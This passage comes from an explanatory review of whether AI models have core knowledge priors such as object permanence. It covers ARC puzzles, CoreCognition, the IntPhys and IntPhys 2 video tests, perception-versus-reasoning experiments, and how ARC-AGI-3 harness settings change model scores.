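| 100 | 52.3% |
| 1,000 | 54.0% |

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of training puzzles. With none, VARC could learn only from the test puzzle and its altered copies, and it scored 26.4%. It scored 43.1% with 16 training puzzles, 49.6% with 80, and 54.5% with all 400. The first 16 puzzles brought more than half of the total gain. Each puzzle has its own rule, so these 16 cannot have contained the rules of most test puzzles. The network probably learned patterns from them that hold for nearly all ARC puzzles, such as shapes tending to stay whole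 when they move.

Generated examples contain human priors because whoever writes the generator decides what can vary without changing the rule. A generator for the sliding-shape puzzle would vary the shapes, colours and distances, but red would always stop when it touched blue. Across a thousand such examples, only contact reliably predicts where the movement ends. The programmer writes the contact prior by hand, as in a DSL, but the network learns it as a statistical pattern.

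The winners of the 2025 contest used this method on a much larger scale. ARC Prize (2025) describes the winning system, NVARC, as driven by synthetic data and partly built from TRM. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the top entries relied on hundreds of thousands of such examples. Such a collection can teach every concept the test assumes and many combinations of them, which raises the question of what the score then measures. SOAR, another 2025 entry, trains a language model on the model's own earlier attempts to write solution programs. ARC Prize reports that it solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-written DSL.

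### Could video teach the same priors?

People already know how things move, fall and collide before they attempt ARC puzzles. Hu and colleagues note that much of this common sense can come from watching the world, and they propose pretraining on large collections of images as a next step.

Video has an advantage over still images because infants find objects mainly by tracking their movement. A network that learns to predict what comes next in a video gets constant evidence that an object's parts move together and that objects reappear from behind obstacles. Acuaviva and colleagues explore pretraining on video in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, which received an honourable mention from ARC Prize in 2025.

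Pretraining a network on video would also give it acquired knowledge, because films show keys opening doors and cars stopping at red lights as well as solid objects colliding. The network would learn its spatial priors from experience, somewhat as a child might, but its developers could no longer say that it had *only* those priors.

### Which priors were necessary?

Models in these experiments could still solve some puzzles whichever core knowledge prior was removed. Networks with one-dimensional positions solved about a quarter of ARC-AGI-1, and VARC solved half of it with one-dimensional positions once it had other visual priors. But every model needs information about which cells are adjacent. If its developers do not provide this information, the model must learn it from training examples, and Li and colleagues found that even a million may not be enough.

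Vakde trained a new network without puzzle labels, and it still reached 24%, which suggests that labels are not essential. TRM solved nothing when Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it the wrong labels, but they changed the labels after training, when the network had already learned to depend on them. Psychologists would not call a label core knowledge, because it is only a place to store a rule.

Other priors helped but were not essential. Training with enlarged grids raised VARC's score by 6.2 points, and labelling the objects slightly raised the scores of Li and colleagues' networks. Vakde reports that a surprising amount of performance remains without altered copies, so symmetry seems to belong in this group too. The experiments provide very little evidence about number and goal-directedness, because none of them added or removed either prior.

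Objectness is the best candidate for a prior that networks learn from data. VARC, TRM and Vakde's transformer contain no rule about which cells form an object, but they solve many puzzles in which whole shapes move or change colour. In one puzzle, some of VARC's layers concentrated on the parts that mattered to the rule: the cells around a central pattern in some layers, and the lines extending from it in eight directions in others. This is evidence that VARC grouped cells usefully in that puzzle, but it does not establish a general concept of objects. CompressARC, which has no training puzzles to learn from, can detect that two cells are adjacent but not that a long chain of cells forms a single connected object. Detecting the chain would require repeating the same small step many times, which Liao and Gu also list among the things CompressARC cannot do.

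## Do current AI models have these priors?

Whether a model has a prior depends on what "have" means. It could mean that the model answers correctly when asked whether a hidden ball still exists, that its predictions go wrong when a ball vanishes, which suggests it expected the ball to stay, or that it relies on the ball's existence in another task without being reminded. Researchers test all three, and the results often differ, even for the same model.

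### Asking a direct question: CoreCognition

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents CoreCognition, a test of 1,503 direct questions about images and videos, covering 12 concepts from developmental psychology. The researchers gave the test to 230 models that accept pictures as well as text, using 11 different prompts. They rotated the answer options so that a model could not gain from habitually choosing the first one. They also collected answers from 20 people and rechecked any question that people consistently got wrong.

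OpenAI's o1 did best of the models, with 74.9% overall compared with 87.0% for people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for o1 and GPT-4o, both models from 2024.

| Concept | What it covers | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where one object ends and the next begins | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Continuity | Objects stay whole across space and time | 78.9 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
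| Permanence | Objects still exist when nobody perceives them | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Spatiality | Positions and distances | 75.6 | 68.0 | 61.2 |
| Perceptual constancy | A thing can look different without changing | 90.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Intuitive physics | How things fall, move and interact | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 |
| Perspective-taking | What someone else sees | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| Conservation | Pouring or rearranging does not change an amount | 88.9 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
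| Hierarchy | Classes within larger classes | 71.9 | 57.5 | 75.5 |
| Intentionality | What someone else wants | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Mechanical reasoning | How mechanisms work | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 |
| Tool use | Using objects to reach a goal | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

The concepts are ordered from early to late in Piaget's stages of child development. Both models match or beat people on intentionality and tool use, which are near the end of the list, but score more than 30 points below people on permanence and perspective-taking. Li and colleagues call this pattern a core knowledge deficit. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) argues that the same deficit explains why language models fail at problems people find easy.

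The pattern depends partly on Piaget's ordering. He places the understanding of intentions late in development, but Spelke counts the representation of agents and their goals among the core systems of infancy. On Spelke's view, the models do well on one core prior and badly on another. CoreCognition has no separate heading for number, another of Spelke's systems, but it includes tool use and mechanical reasoning, which go well beyond core knowledge.

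Of the 30 models with published results by concept, 23 score above 50% on intentionality and no higher than 55% on perspective-taking. The other seven score 24% to 35% on intentionality and 55% to 83% on perspective-taking. Six of those seven are reasoning models, yet the paper's text reports that reasoning models did worse at perspective-taking. Such a clean split may come from inconsistent scoring or labelling, so individual scores may be unreliable.

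### Model size, reasoning and prompts

The open models in the study had between 1 billion and 110 billion weights. Li and colleagues measured the effect of size by fitting a straight line to the models' scores on each concept. Larger models did better on the three concepts of Piaget's last stage. Size helped significantly less on seven of the nine earlier concepts, and larger models did worse on perspective-taking. Training models to reason step by step made no significant difference on 10 of the 12 concepts.

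Most of the prompts did not help either, but a short description of the concept behind the question raised accuracy by more than 6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the description helps a model retrieve knowledge it already contains in scattered form. KAAR, the system that describes core knowledge priors to a language model in stages, raised accuracy on ARC puzzles by about as much. If Li and colleagues are right, some wrong answers come from models that have the relevant knowledge but do not apply it without a cue.

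All these results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Later models differ in training as well as size, so the flat trend across model sizes does not predict how the models of late 2026 would score.

### A ball under a cup and a bridge that narrows

In one of the object permanence items, a video shows a ball disappearing under one of several cups. The cups change places, and the model has to say where the ball is. The idea comes from infant experiments, but besides object permanence, the item requires the model to follow the right cup through every swap, which is difficult if it receives only some of the video's frames. A model that names the wrong cup has lost track of the ball, but its answer still implies that the ball is hidden somewhere. An answer that the ball no longer exists would be much better evidence that the model lacks object permanence.

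Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions harder than those in children's tests because they consider the models' knowledge comparable to that of well-educated adults. This makes low scores on the simplest concepts harder to interpret.

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. To detect this, the researchers paired 45 items with altered twins, a method they call concept hacking. Each twin has the same question and irrelevant details, but the opposite answer is correct. In an invented example based on the cup video, the question is whether the ball is under one of the cups. The answer is yes for the original, but no for a twin in which the ball rolls out and off the table during the shuffle. A model that has only learned how cup games usually go would say yes both times.

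A published pair tests perceptual constancy. The original picture shows a bridge of uniform width stretching out to sea, so it only appears to narrow. In the twin, the bridge really does taper. Li and colleagues interpret the possible results as follows:

| Original | Altered twin | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Shortcut |
| Wrong | Right or wrong | Core knowledge deficit |

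In *Evaluating Vision Language Models Through Concept Hacking*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that none of 209 models came close to human level on 45 pairs of tasks, each an original and its twin. Most models scored above chance on both versions, but almost none did equally well on both. Some of the strongest, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the twins. The pairs cover nine concepts, and an average of five pairs per concept is too few to establish which concepts a model lacks.

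Calling an error on the twin a shortcut may also be too simple. GPT-4o explained that the lines of the tapering bridge "create an illusion of decreasing width", which would have been correct for the original. It assumed that distant things only look smaller, and kept that assumption even when the picture contradicted it. The assumption is a prior, which the model held too firmly or applied without looking closely enough. A test that counts the error as missing knowledge confuses lacking a prior with misapplying one.

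Another drawback of direct questions is that they require language, and a model can answer some of them without ever having seen an object. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested LaMDA, an early Google language model, on infant experiments retold in words. LaMDA scored 3.92 on object permanence but only 1.64, on the same scale, on tracking objects added and removed behind a curtain. A model may also see something correctly but describe it badly, so *BabyVision* (2026), a visual test that compares models with children of different ages, keeps language to a minimum and also lets models answer by producing images.

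### Surprise as a prediction error

Researchers can adapt the looking-time method to models that do not produce text. *IntPhys* (2018) introduced a set of videos for this purpose, with tests of permanence, constant shape and continuous movement. Researchers show a model two videos that differ only in one physically impossible event. They measure "surprise" instead of looking time. Surprise is the gap between what the model predicted and what the video then showed. The model gets the pair right if the gap is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would get half the pairs right.

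In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Meta's V-JEPA. V-JEPA is trained on videos with parts blanked out. One network turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, known as representations, and another predicts the representations of the missing parts. Because V-JEPA predicts representations instead of every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves. Its developers gave it no rule about objects and did not train it to spot impossible events.

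In February 2025, V-JEPA got 98% of the IntPhys pairs right. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, two other sets of videos. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. So did the language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to identify the impossible video.

The results also varied by principle. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored between 71% and 86% on permanence, depending on the set of videos, and 98% on whether objects need support. On solidity and collisions, it did not significantly beat untrained networks. For each model and principle, the researchers chose the number of preceding frames that gave the best result, so the scores are upper estimates.

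DeepMind's PLATO, which represents a scene as separate objects, learned physical expectations from video in 2022. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) counts this kind of model among those with built-in priors because it relies on outlines of the objects. V-JEPA's success on IntPhys showed that a model could learn some of the same expectations without such outlines.

### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues then made a harder version of the test, IntPhys 2. Its 1,416 videos have realistic scenery, and the camera moves in many of them. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. The videos cover permanence, solidity, continuous movement and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

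The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path:

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick obstacle on the path | Possible | Impossible |
| No obstacle | Impossible | Possible |

A model that always assigns more surprise to a change of course gets one pair right and the other wrong. To do better, it has to connect the movement with the obstacle. The bias towards familiar events that complicated the rotating-screen experiment therefore cannot produce a good score by itself.

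These are the results from mid-2025, in percent. For most models, Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings and reported the best.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | 53.8 | 53.2 |
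| People | Not reported | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA's score fell from near-perfect almost to chance, although three of the four principles closely match ones it had passed. Either its expectations hold only in simple scenes, or they are general and it cannot apply them here. Memory is a likely obstacle. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, so it may have no information about a ball that stays hidden for longer. People did best on permanence, scoring at least 99%, while V-JEPA scored 63% with a fixed camera and 68% with a moving one. Bordes and colleagues warn that these subsets are small.

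The first column also complicates Garrido and colleagues' explanation for V-JEPA's success, which is that it predicts representations instead of pixels. Cosmos-4B, an Nvidia video generator that Bordes and colleagues classify as a pixel predictor, scored 85.4% on the same videos.

### Surprise in the wrong place

A surprise score usually averages a model's prediction errors over the whole picture, so errors unrelated to an impossible event can produce the right result by accident. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible and measured surprise only at those places and times. They trained a V-JEPA model on recordings from head cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months and tested it on 150 pairs of videos from Physical Concepts, a set that PLATO's developers created.

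| | Right at the place of the violation | Wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole scene | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole scene | 24 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 of the 150 pairs. In 19 of the 66 pairs that the usual method counts as correct, the model's surprise was no higher at the spot where something impossible happened. The model was at an early stage of training and scored below chance on both measures. But a similar model trained on other children's recordings scored about 80% on continuity by the usual method and 54% by the local one. Local measurement raised the score of a larger V-JEPA trained on ordinary videos from about 68% to 73%. Infant studies have a similar problem, because total looking time does not show what held an infant's attention.

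Another approach, described in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), uses simple classifiers to predict from a video generator's internal activity whether an IntPhys 2 video is possible. In June 2026 their accuracy was about 55% to 68%, depending on the model and the principle. These figures are not comparable with surprise scores, because researchers trained the classifiers to find the violations. The results show that the activity contains some relevant information, whether or not the generator uses it.

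Surprise tests on simpler material still give clear results. *LeWorldModel* (March 2026) reported that a small model of that name showed consistently more surprise when objects in three simulated environments jumped to a random place.

### Using an assumption without a reminder

A video generator has to continue a scene without being asked about physics. If it has a prior that unsupported objects fall, a box that sticks out too far over a table edge should fall in its video. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of its tipping point and the same box just past it. The generator receives one picture at a time, with a neutral description of the possible outcomes. It passes a pair only if both videos end correctly.

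Random guessing would pass a quarter of the pairs. In November 2026 the best of 11 generators, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%. It reached 31.3% on realistic scenes, but no generator exceeded 5.3% on simulated ones. Scores can fall below chance because a generator that shows the same outcome for both pictures never passes. Such a generator might produce a realistic falling box each time, so judging each video separately would not reveal the problem.

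When Luo and colleagues moved an object in equal steps, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words, changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that changed the true outcome and on only 15% of those that did not. The pictures therefore contained information about the outcome, but the video generators changed their predictions about equally often in both cases. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 passed 73.7% of the pairs when the prompt revealed the outcome, so poor drawing was not the main problem.

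Passing this test requires precision as well as a prior, since a generator could expect unsupported boxes to fall and still misjudge a few millimetres of overhang. But some of the pairs differ obviously, and the generators' predictions hardly changed even as objects moved from one side of the tipping point to the other.

*One Model, Two Physical Stories* (2026) compares the text and video produced by a single series of models. In September 2026, the text answers to all 22 physics questions were correct, but the generated videos often violated the same physics. Giving the video generator the correct prediction helped in some cases but did not consistently close the gap. Testing only the text or only the videos would have led a researcher to opposite conclusions about whether the model had the relevant knowledge.

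*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tests video generators on a wider range of tasks, and programs score the videos from 0 to 1 by fixed rules. One of its five categories, Knowledge, draws on core knowledge theory. That category includes object permanence and solidity, but also learned skills such as comparing numerals and manipulating symbols.

| Knowledge category, 2026 | Task types in the suite's training data | New task types |
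|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Wan2.2, before training on the suite | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Wan2.2, after training on the suite | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Training on 500,000 examples nearly doubled Wan2.2's scores, including on task types it had not been trained on. Across all five categories, most of the improvement came from the first 200,000 examples. One category combines core and acquired knowledge, so its scores cannot show which of the two a generator lacks or has gained.

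ARC puzzles also require a model to use priors without being prompted, so a model's correct answer to a question about object permanence is weak evidence that it will apply that prior in a grid.

### What learned permanence says about innate priors

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. V-JEPA supports this for object permanence in machines, at least in simple scenes. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance on IntPhys, so its design alone did not supply the expectation that objects persist. *Modeling infant object perception as program induction* (Fränken, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with a very different learner. After a few examples from each of eight miniature worlds, a general-purpose program learned that objects are rigid and persist. Fränken and colleagues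 suggest that infants might simply learn these things very early.

This weakens one argument for innateness, that nothing could learn permanence from experience alone, but it does not show that infants learn it that way. V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every IntPhys principle when its developers cut its training material to 128 hours of video. An infant could probably see that much, but the developers kept the total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times.

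V-JEPA also learned different expectations from infants. It did badly on solidity and collisions, whereas three-month-olds already expect that a hand must touch an object to affect it. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself. Three-month-olds have little experience handling objects, so if they learn about contact from experience, they probably learn it in some other way.

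Newborn animals provide more direct evidence. A forum post, *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, describes an experiment in which four chicks grew up in a "natural" virtual world and four in an "unnatural" one. When an object disappeared behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near that screen, at least for the first 15 to 30 seconds. The two groups did not differ. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain if chicks learn object permanence only by watching how objects behave.

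A fair comparison between people and machines depends more on whether a prior works in unfamiliar scenes than on where the prior came from. People, whose priors do work in such scenes, scored above 90% on IntPhys 2 after watching ten sample videos.

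## Does a low score show weak reasoning or a missing prior?

A model that fails the sliding-shape puzzle may have reasoned badly or may never have found the red shape, and its score does not show which. Some researchers think misreading the scene explains most of the gap between models and people on such tests. In interactive games, the model may also have lost track of what it worked out a few moves earlier.

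*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same ARC puzzle twice, once as coloured squares and once as nested lists of digits. The puzzle is far harder for a person to solve as digits, although the person reasons no worse. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that ARC favours human vision, and that models score badly mainly because they lack it.

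### Describing first, reasoning second

To test this, Wang and colleagues split the work into two stages. In the perception stage, a model that accepts both images and text describes each image without seeing the others. In the reasoning stage, a model receives the whole puzzle, with the descriptions alongside the images, and has to find the rule and answer. A puzzle's rule lies in how its images relate to each other, so a model that sees only one image can't include the rule in its description. For comparison, a model gets the same puzzles as images only and answers in a single step.

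The study used three sets of puzzles that resemble ARC, but not ARC itself. Mini-ARC has the same format with smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler changes. Bongard-LOGO is a computer-drawn version of Bongard's problems. The solver sees one group of drawings that share a concept and another group that lack it, and decides which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE tests reasoning about causes. The solver sees six scenes with various objects and a pink board that is lit or unlit, then says whether the board will light up for a new combination of objects or whether the evidence leaves this open.

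| Puzzles | Model | Correct from images alone | Correct with descriptions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model | 22.0% | 34.5% |

The gains are all between 11 and 13 percentage points, but they don't all mean the same thing. ACRE has three possible answers, so guessing would get 33% right if each question counts separately. LLaVA-1.5 therefore rose from below chance to about chance, which is little evidence that poor perception was holding back good reasoning. The rise on Mini-ARC is more convincing because a whole output grid is nearly impossible to guess, though GPT-4o still failed four puzzles out of five.

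In a second experiment on ACRE, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, which raised the score to 82.5%. GPT-4o working alone from the images scored 93.0%. Better descriptions therefore closed 60.5 of the 71 points between the two models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between them is in perception. This seems right for ACRE, but little reasoning remains once someone has named the objects in each scene and noted whether the board was lit. A puzzle with a more complicated rule might have revealed weaker reasoning in LLaVA-1.5.

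### Where the errors went

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for samples of 50 or 100 puzzles and attributed each wrong answer to the earliest step that failed. A solver has to perceive the demonstrations, infer the rule, perceive the test input and apply the rule to it.

| Puzzles and input | Solved | Misread the demonstrations | Inferred the wrong rule | Misread the test | Misapplied the rule |
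|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images | 6 | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mini-ARC, descriptions added | 13 | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Bongard-LOGO, images | 62 | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Bongard-LOGO, descriptions added | 73 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| ACRE, images | 12 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions added | 18 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions added | 41 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

When the models worked from images alone, misreading accounted for 103 of the 120 errors, or 86%. (Wang and colleagues put the overall share at about 80%.) The count includes only the earliest error in each failure, and if a model misreads the demonstrations, its answer doesn't show whether it would have found the rule from a correct reading. Better perception therefore might not have fixed all 86% of the failures.

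The rows with descriptions provide part of the missing information. When the same model does both stages, the three sets together have 41 fewer misreadings than before. Solved puzzles rose by only 24, and reasoning errors rose by 17. So in about two cases out of five, removing a misreading uncovered a reasoning error.

Mini-ARC is the closest of the three to ARC. With descriptions, GPT-4o read 26 of the 50 puzzles correctly and solved 13 of those. From images alone, it read 11 correctly and solved 6, so in both cases it solved about half of the puzzles it read correctly. If that rate also held for the puzzles it misread, GPT-4o would solve about 50% with perfect perception. That is far above its actual score, but it would still fail half the puzzles because of weak reasoning. The estimate may be generous, since puzzles that are hard to read may also have harder rules.

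### What a description gives away

The experiment's weak point is the content of the descriptions. Wang and colleagues told the describing model to focus on what people notice, such as objects and their colours and shapes. They argue that this cannot make the rule easier to infer, because the model describes each image separately, and that any gain must therefore come from better perception.

A good description of the first sliding-shape grid would be "a red L-shape on the left and a blue square on the right, with three empty columns between them". It reduces 14 numbers to two shapes and a gap, and the solver needs the length of that gap to find the rule, which the description doesn't mention. It also leaves out irrelevant facts, such as how many zeros each row has. The solver still has to compare the input with the output, but has far fewer candidate rules to consider. Choosing what to mention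 is part of abstraction, and the prompt supplied some of that abstraction through the objectness prior.

A description can also group cells into objects too early. The red cells in the earlier grid could be three objects, two or one, and only the demonstration pairs could show which count was correct. Describing one grid at a time keeps the rule out of the description, but it also denies the model the evidence it needs to group the cells correctly. This may explain some of the 24 Mini-ARC puzzles that GPT-4o still misread, but the error counts do not separate wrong groupings from mistakes about colour or position.

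Wang and colleagues used one prompt for a whole set of puzzles, which limits how much it could help with any single puzzle. Their experiment is cleaner in this respect than that of Xu and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 object lists that used a grouping already known to lead to the solution.

Writing a description might also help because it gives a model more text to work through before it answers. This can't fully explain the results on ACRE, because LLaVA-1.5 had descriptions in both of its two-stage versions, and its score still rose from 34.5% to 82.5% when GPT-4o wrote them. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation for GPT-4o on Mini-ARC.

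An earlier test, *MARVEL* (Yifan Jiang and colleagues, 2024), checked models' perception directly, without giving them hints. It paired 770 visual puzzles, built on six patterns from core knowledge, with simpler questions about what each puzzle contains. A model that cannot answer these questions is unlikely to solve the puzzle by reasoning, and if it gets the puzzle right, it may have guessed. Nine models scored near chance on the puzzles, roughly 40 percentage points below people. They were also close to chance on the questions about visual details, and they counted a puzzle's panels correctly less than 45% of the time.

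*MARVEL* therefore showed that models had a perception problem without supplying any descriptions. It provided much less evidence about reasoning, because a model that can't count the panels fails before it can look for a pattern in them.

### One game level in four forms

ARC-AGI-3 demands more perception than the grid puzzles. A game frame can have 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, so a model that receives it as text has to interpret 4,096 numbers, then another 4,096 after its next move. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that models do badly because of this perceptual demand rather than poor planning. On October 12, 2026, Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of the game ls20 in four forms. People need about ten actions to complete the level. The last column applies the test's scoring formula to Banwait's numbers.

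| What the model received | Actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|
| The frame as integers | 200 to 300, without finishing | 0% |
| The frame as an image | 12 to 24 | 17% to 69% |
| The image, with the terrain, gauges and matching colours spelled out | 12 | 69% |
| The same, with the ability to write and run Python code | 6 | 115%, the maximum |

The comparison rests on one level and one trial. Banwait acknowledges this and says its purpose is to expose a type of failure, not to estimate how often it happens. The action counts are also imprecise, since two of the forms have a range despite the single trial. The drop from 12 actions to six came from letting the model run a search program, not from a change in perception. The remaining difference, between integers and an image, is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, at least for this model on this level. Format also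 affects results on ConceptARC, where other researchers have compared text with images.

Banwait then tried a harder level of the same game. With only screenshots, the model used up its actions on objects that did nothing, but with a written briefing it finished in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan all along and had failed because it misperceived the game.

The briefing, however, explained what each object was for, how the game worked and which parts depended on which. *ARC-AGI-3* requires an agent to infer goals and build an internal model of the game for itself. So the experiment is decent evidence that the model could plan once it understood the game. It doesn't show whether the model had failed to see the objects or had seen them but failed to work out what they did. Banwait's term for the problem, "perceptual misinduction", covers both, since it means a wrong belief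 about what an object is or does.

Banwait also built an agent, Sarbloh, around a program that analyses each frame before an open model sees it. The program finds the objects, follows them from frame to frame, and computes which areas are enclosed, which are reachable and which shapes are symmetrical. It uses fixed rules with no learning and takes about 35 milliseconds per frame. The agent passes the results to the model as a short briefing.

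This allowed a test on complete games, where the effect was much smaller. In single runs of the public games, Sarbloh's efficiency score was 59.4% without the briefing and 63.5% with it. That four-point difference could easily be luck, and it only modestly supports the claim that perception determines performance. The effect may have been smaller partly because the model could write code in both runs, and so could analyse the frames itself.

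### Forgetting between moves

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do during a test. In July 2026, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness turned out to be lowering one model's score for reasons unrelated to perception. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

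OpenAI's researchers found two causes in the harness. The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded this reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. If each cell of a full-sized frame takes one character, about 42 frames fit within that limit.

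OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and it replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarizes the model's history when it grows too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

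The model received each frame as text, so any trouble it had perceiving the digits should have affected it equally with and without the new settings. The extra 25 points came from remembering more. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its model, but any of its customers can use the settings, and the ARC Prize Foundation later found the same kind of gap in its own tests.

Forgetting is easy to mistake for bad reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation analyzed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of below 1% to three recurring reasoning errors. That analysis prompted OpenAI to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, and at first its researchers also had the impression that the model was not very bright. The models differ, so OpenAI's finding does not refute the foundation's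 analysis. But a model that keeps returning to a failed idea produces much the same transcript whether it reasons badly or has forgotten trying the idea.

Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that were built to solve the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are open to all users and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. This fits his view of priors. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning gives it no knowledge of grids or games, whereas a program like Banwait's, which looks for enclosures and symmetries in ARC frames, supplies core knowledge that the model might lack.

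### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines by what the model can carry forward. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its reasoning between moves, and the system compacts long conversations.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model with a large published gap between its scores with the Standard harness and with the adapter. Its best scores were 62.7% and 99.9% respectively, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's figures for later models.

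| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

The adapter scores for the last three match those in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. *Results* is the only source for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%. That is far above the model's standard score, so it presumably comes from the adapter.

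The ranking depends on the harness: Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. Mixing harnesses can also distort comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8% in two months.

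How long GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each move made a great difference with one harness and almost none with the other:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Apart from the odd result at "none", the standard score rose with each increase in effort. This may be because a model that loses its reasoning has to rebuild its understanding of the game before each move, and does so better with more time. With the adapter, it has less to rebuild. But the adapter also added more than 60 points at "none", where there should be hardly any private reasoning to preserve, so the better handling of the game's history probably matters too.

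These gaps between harnesses can't come from a missing core knowledge prior, since the same model played with both. GPT-6 Astra's notes are also direct evidence that it could find objects in the frames. In one game it recorded the player's coordinates and noted that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

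Which harness is fairer depends on what the tester wants to know. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, which is a good argument for using the adapter to compare models with people. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model identically, and because the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. On that view, deciding what to write down is one of the abilities under test, so a low Standard score could reflect poor note-taking rather than poor perception or a poor grasp of the game.

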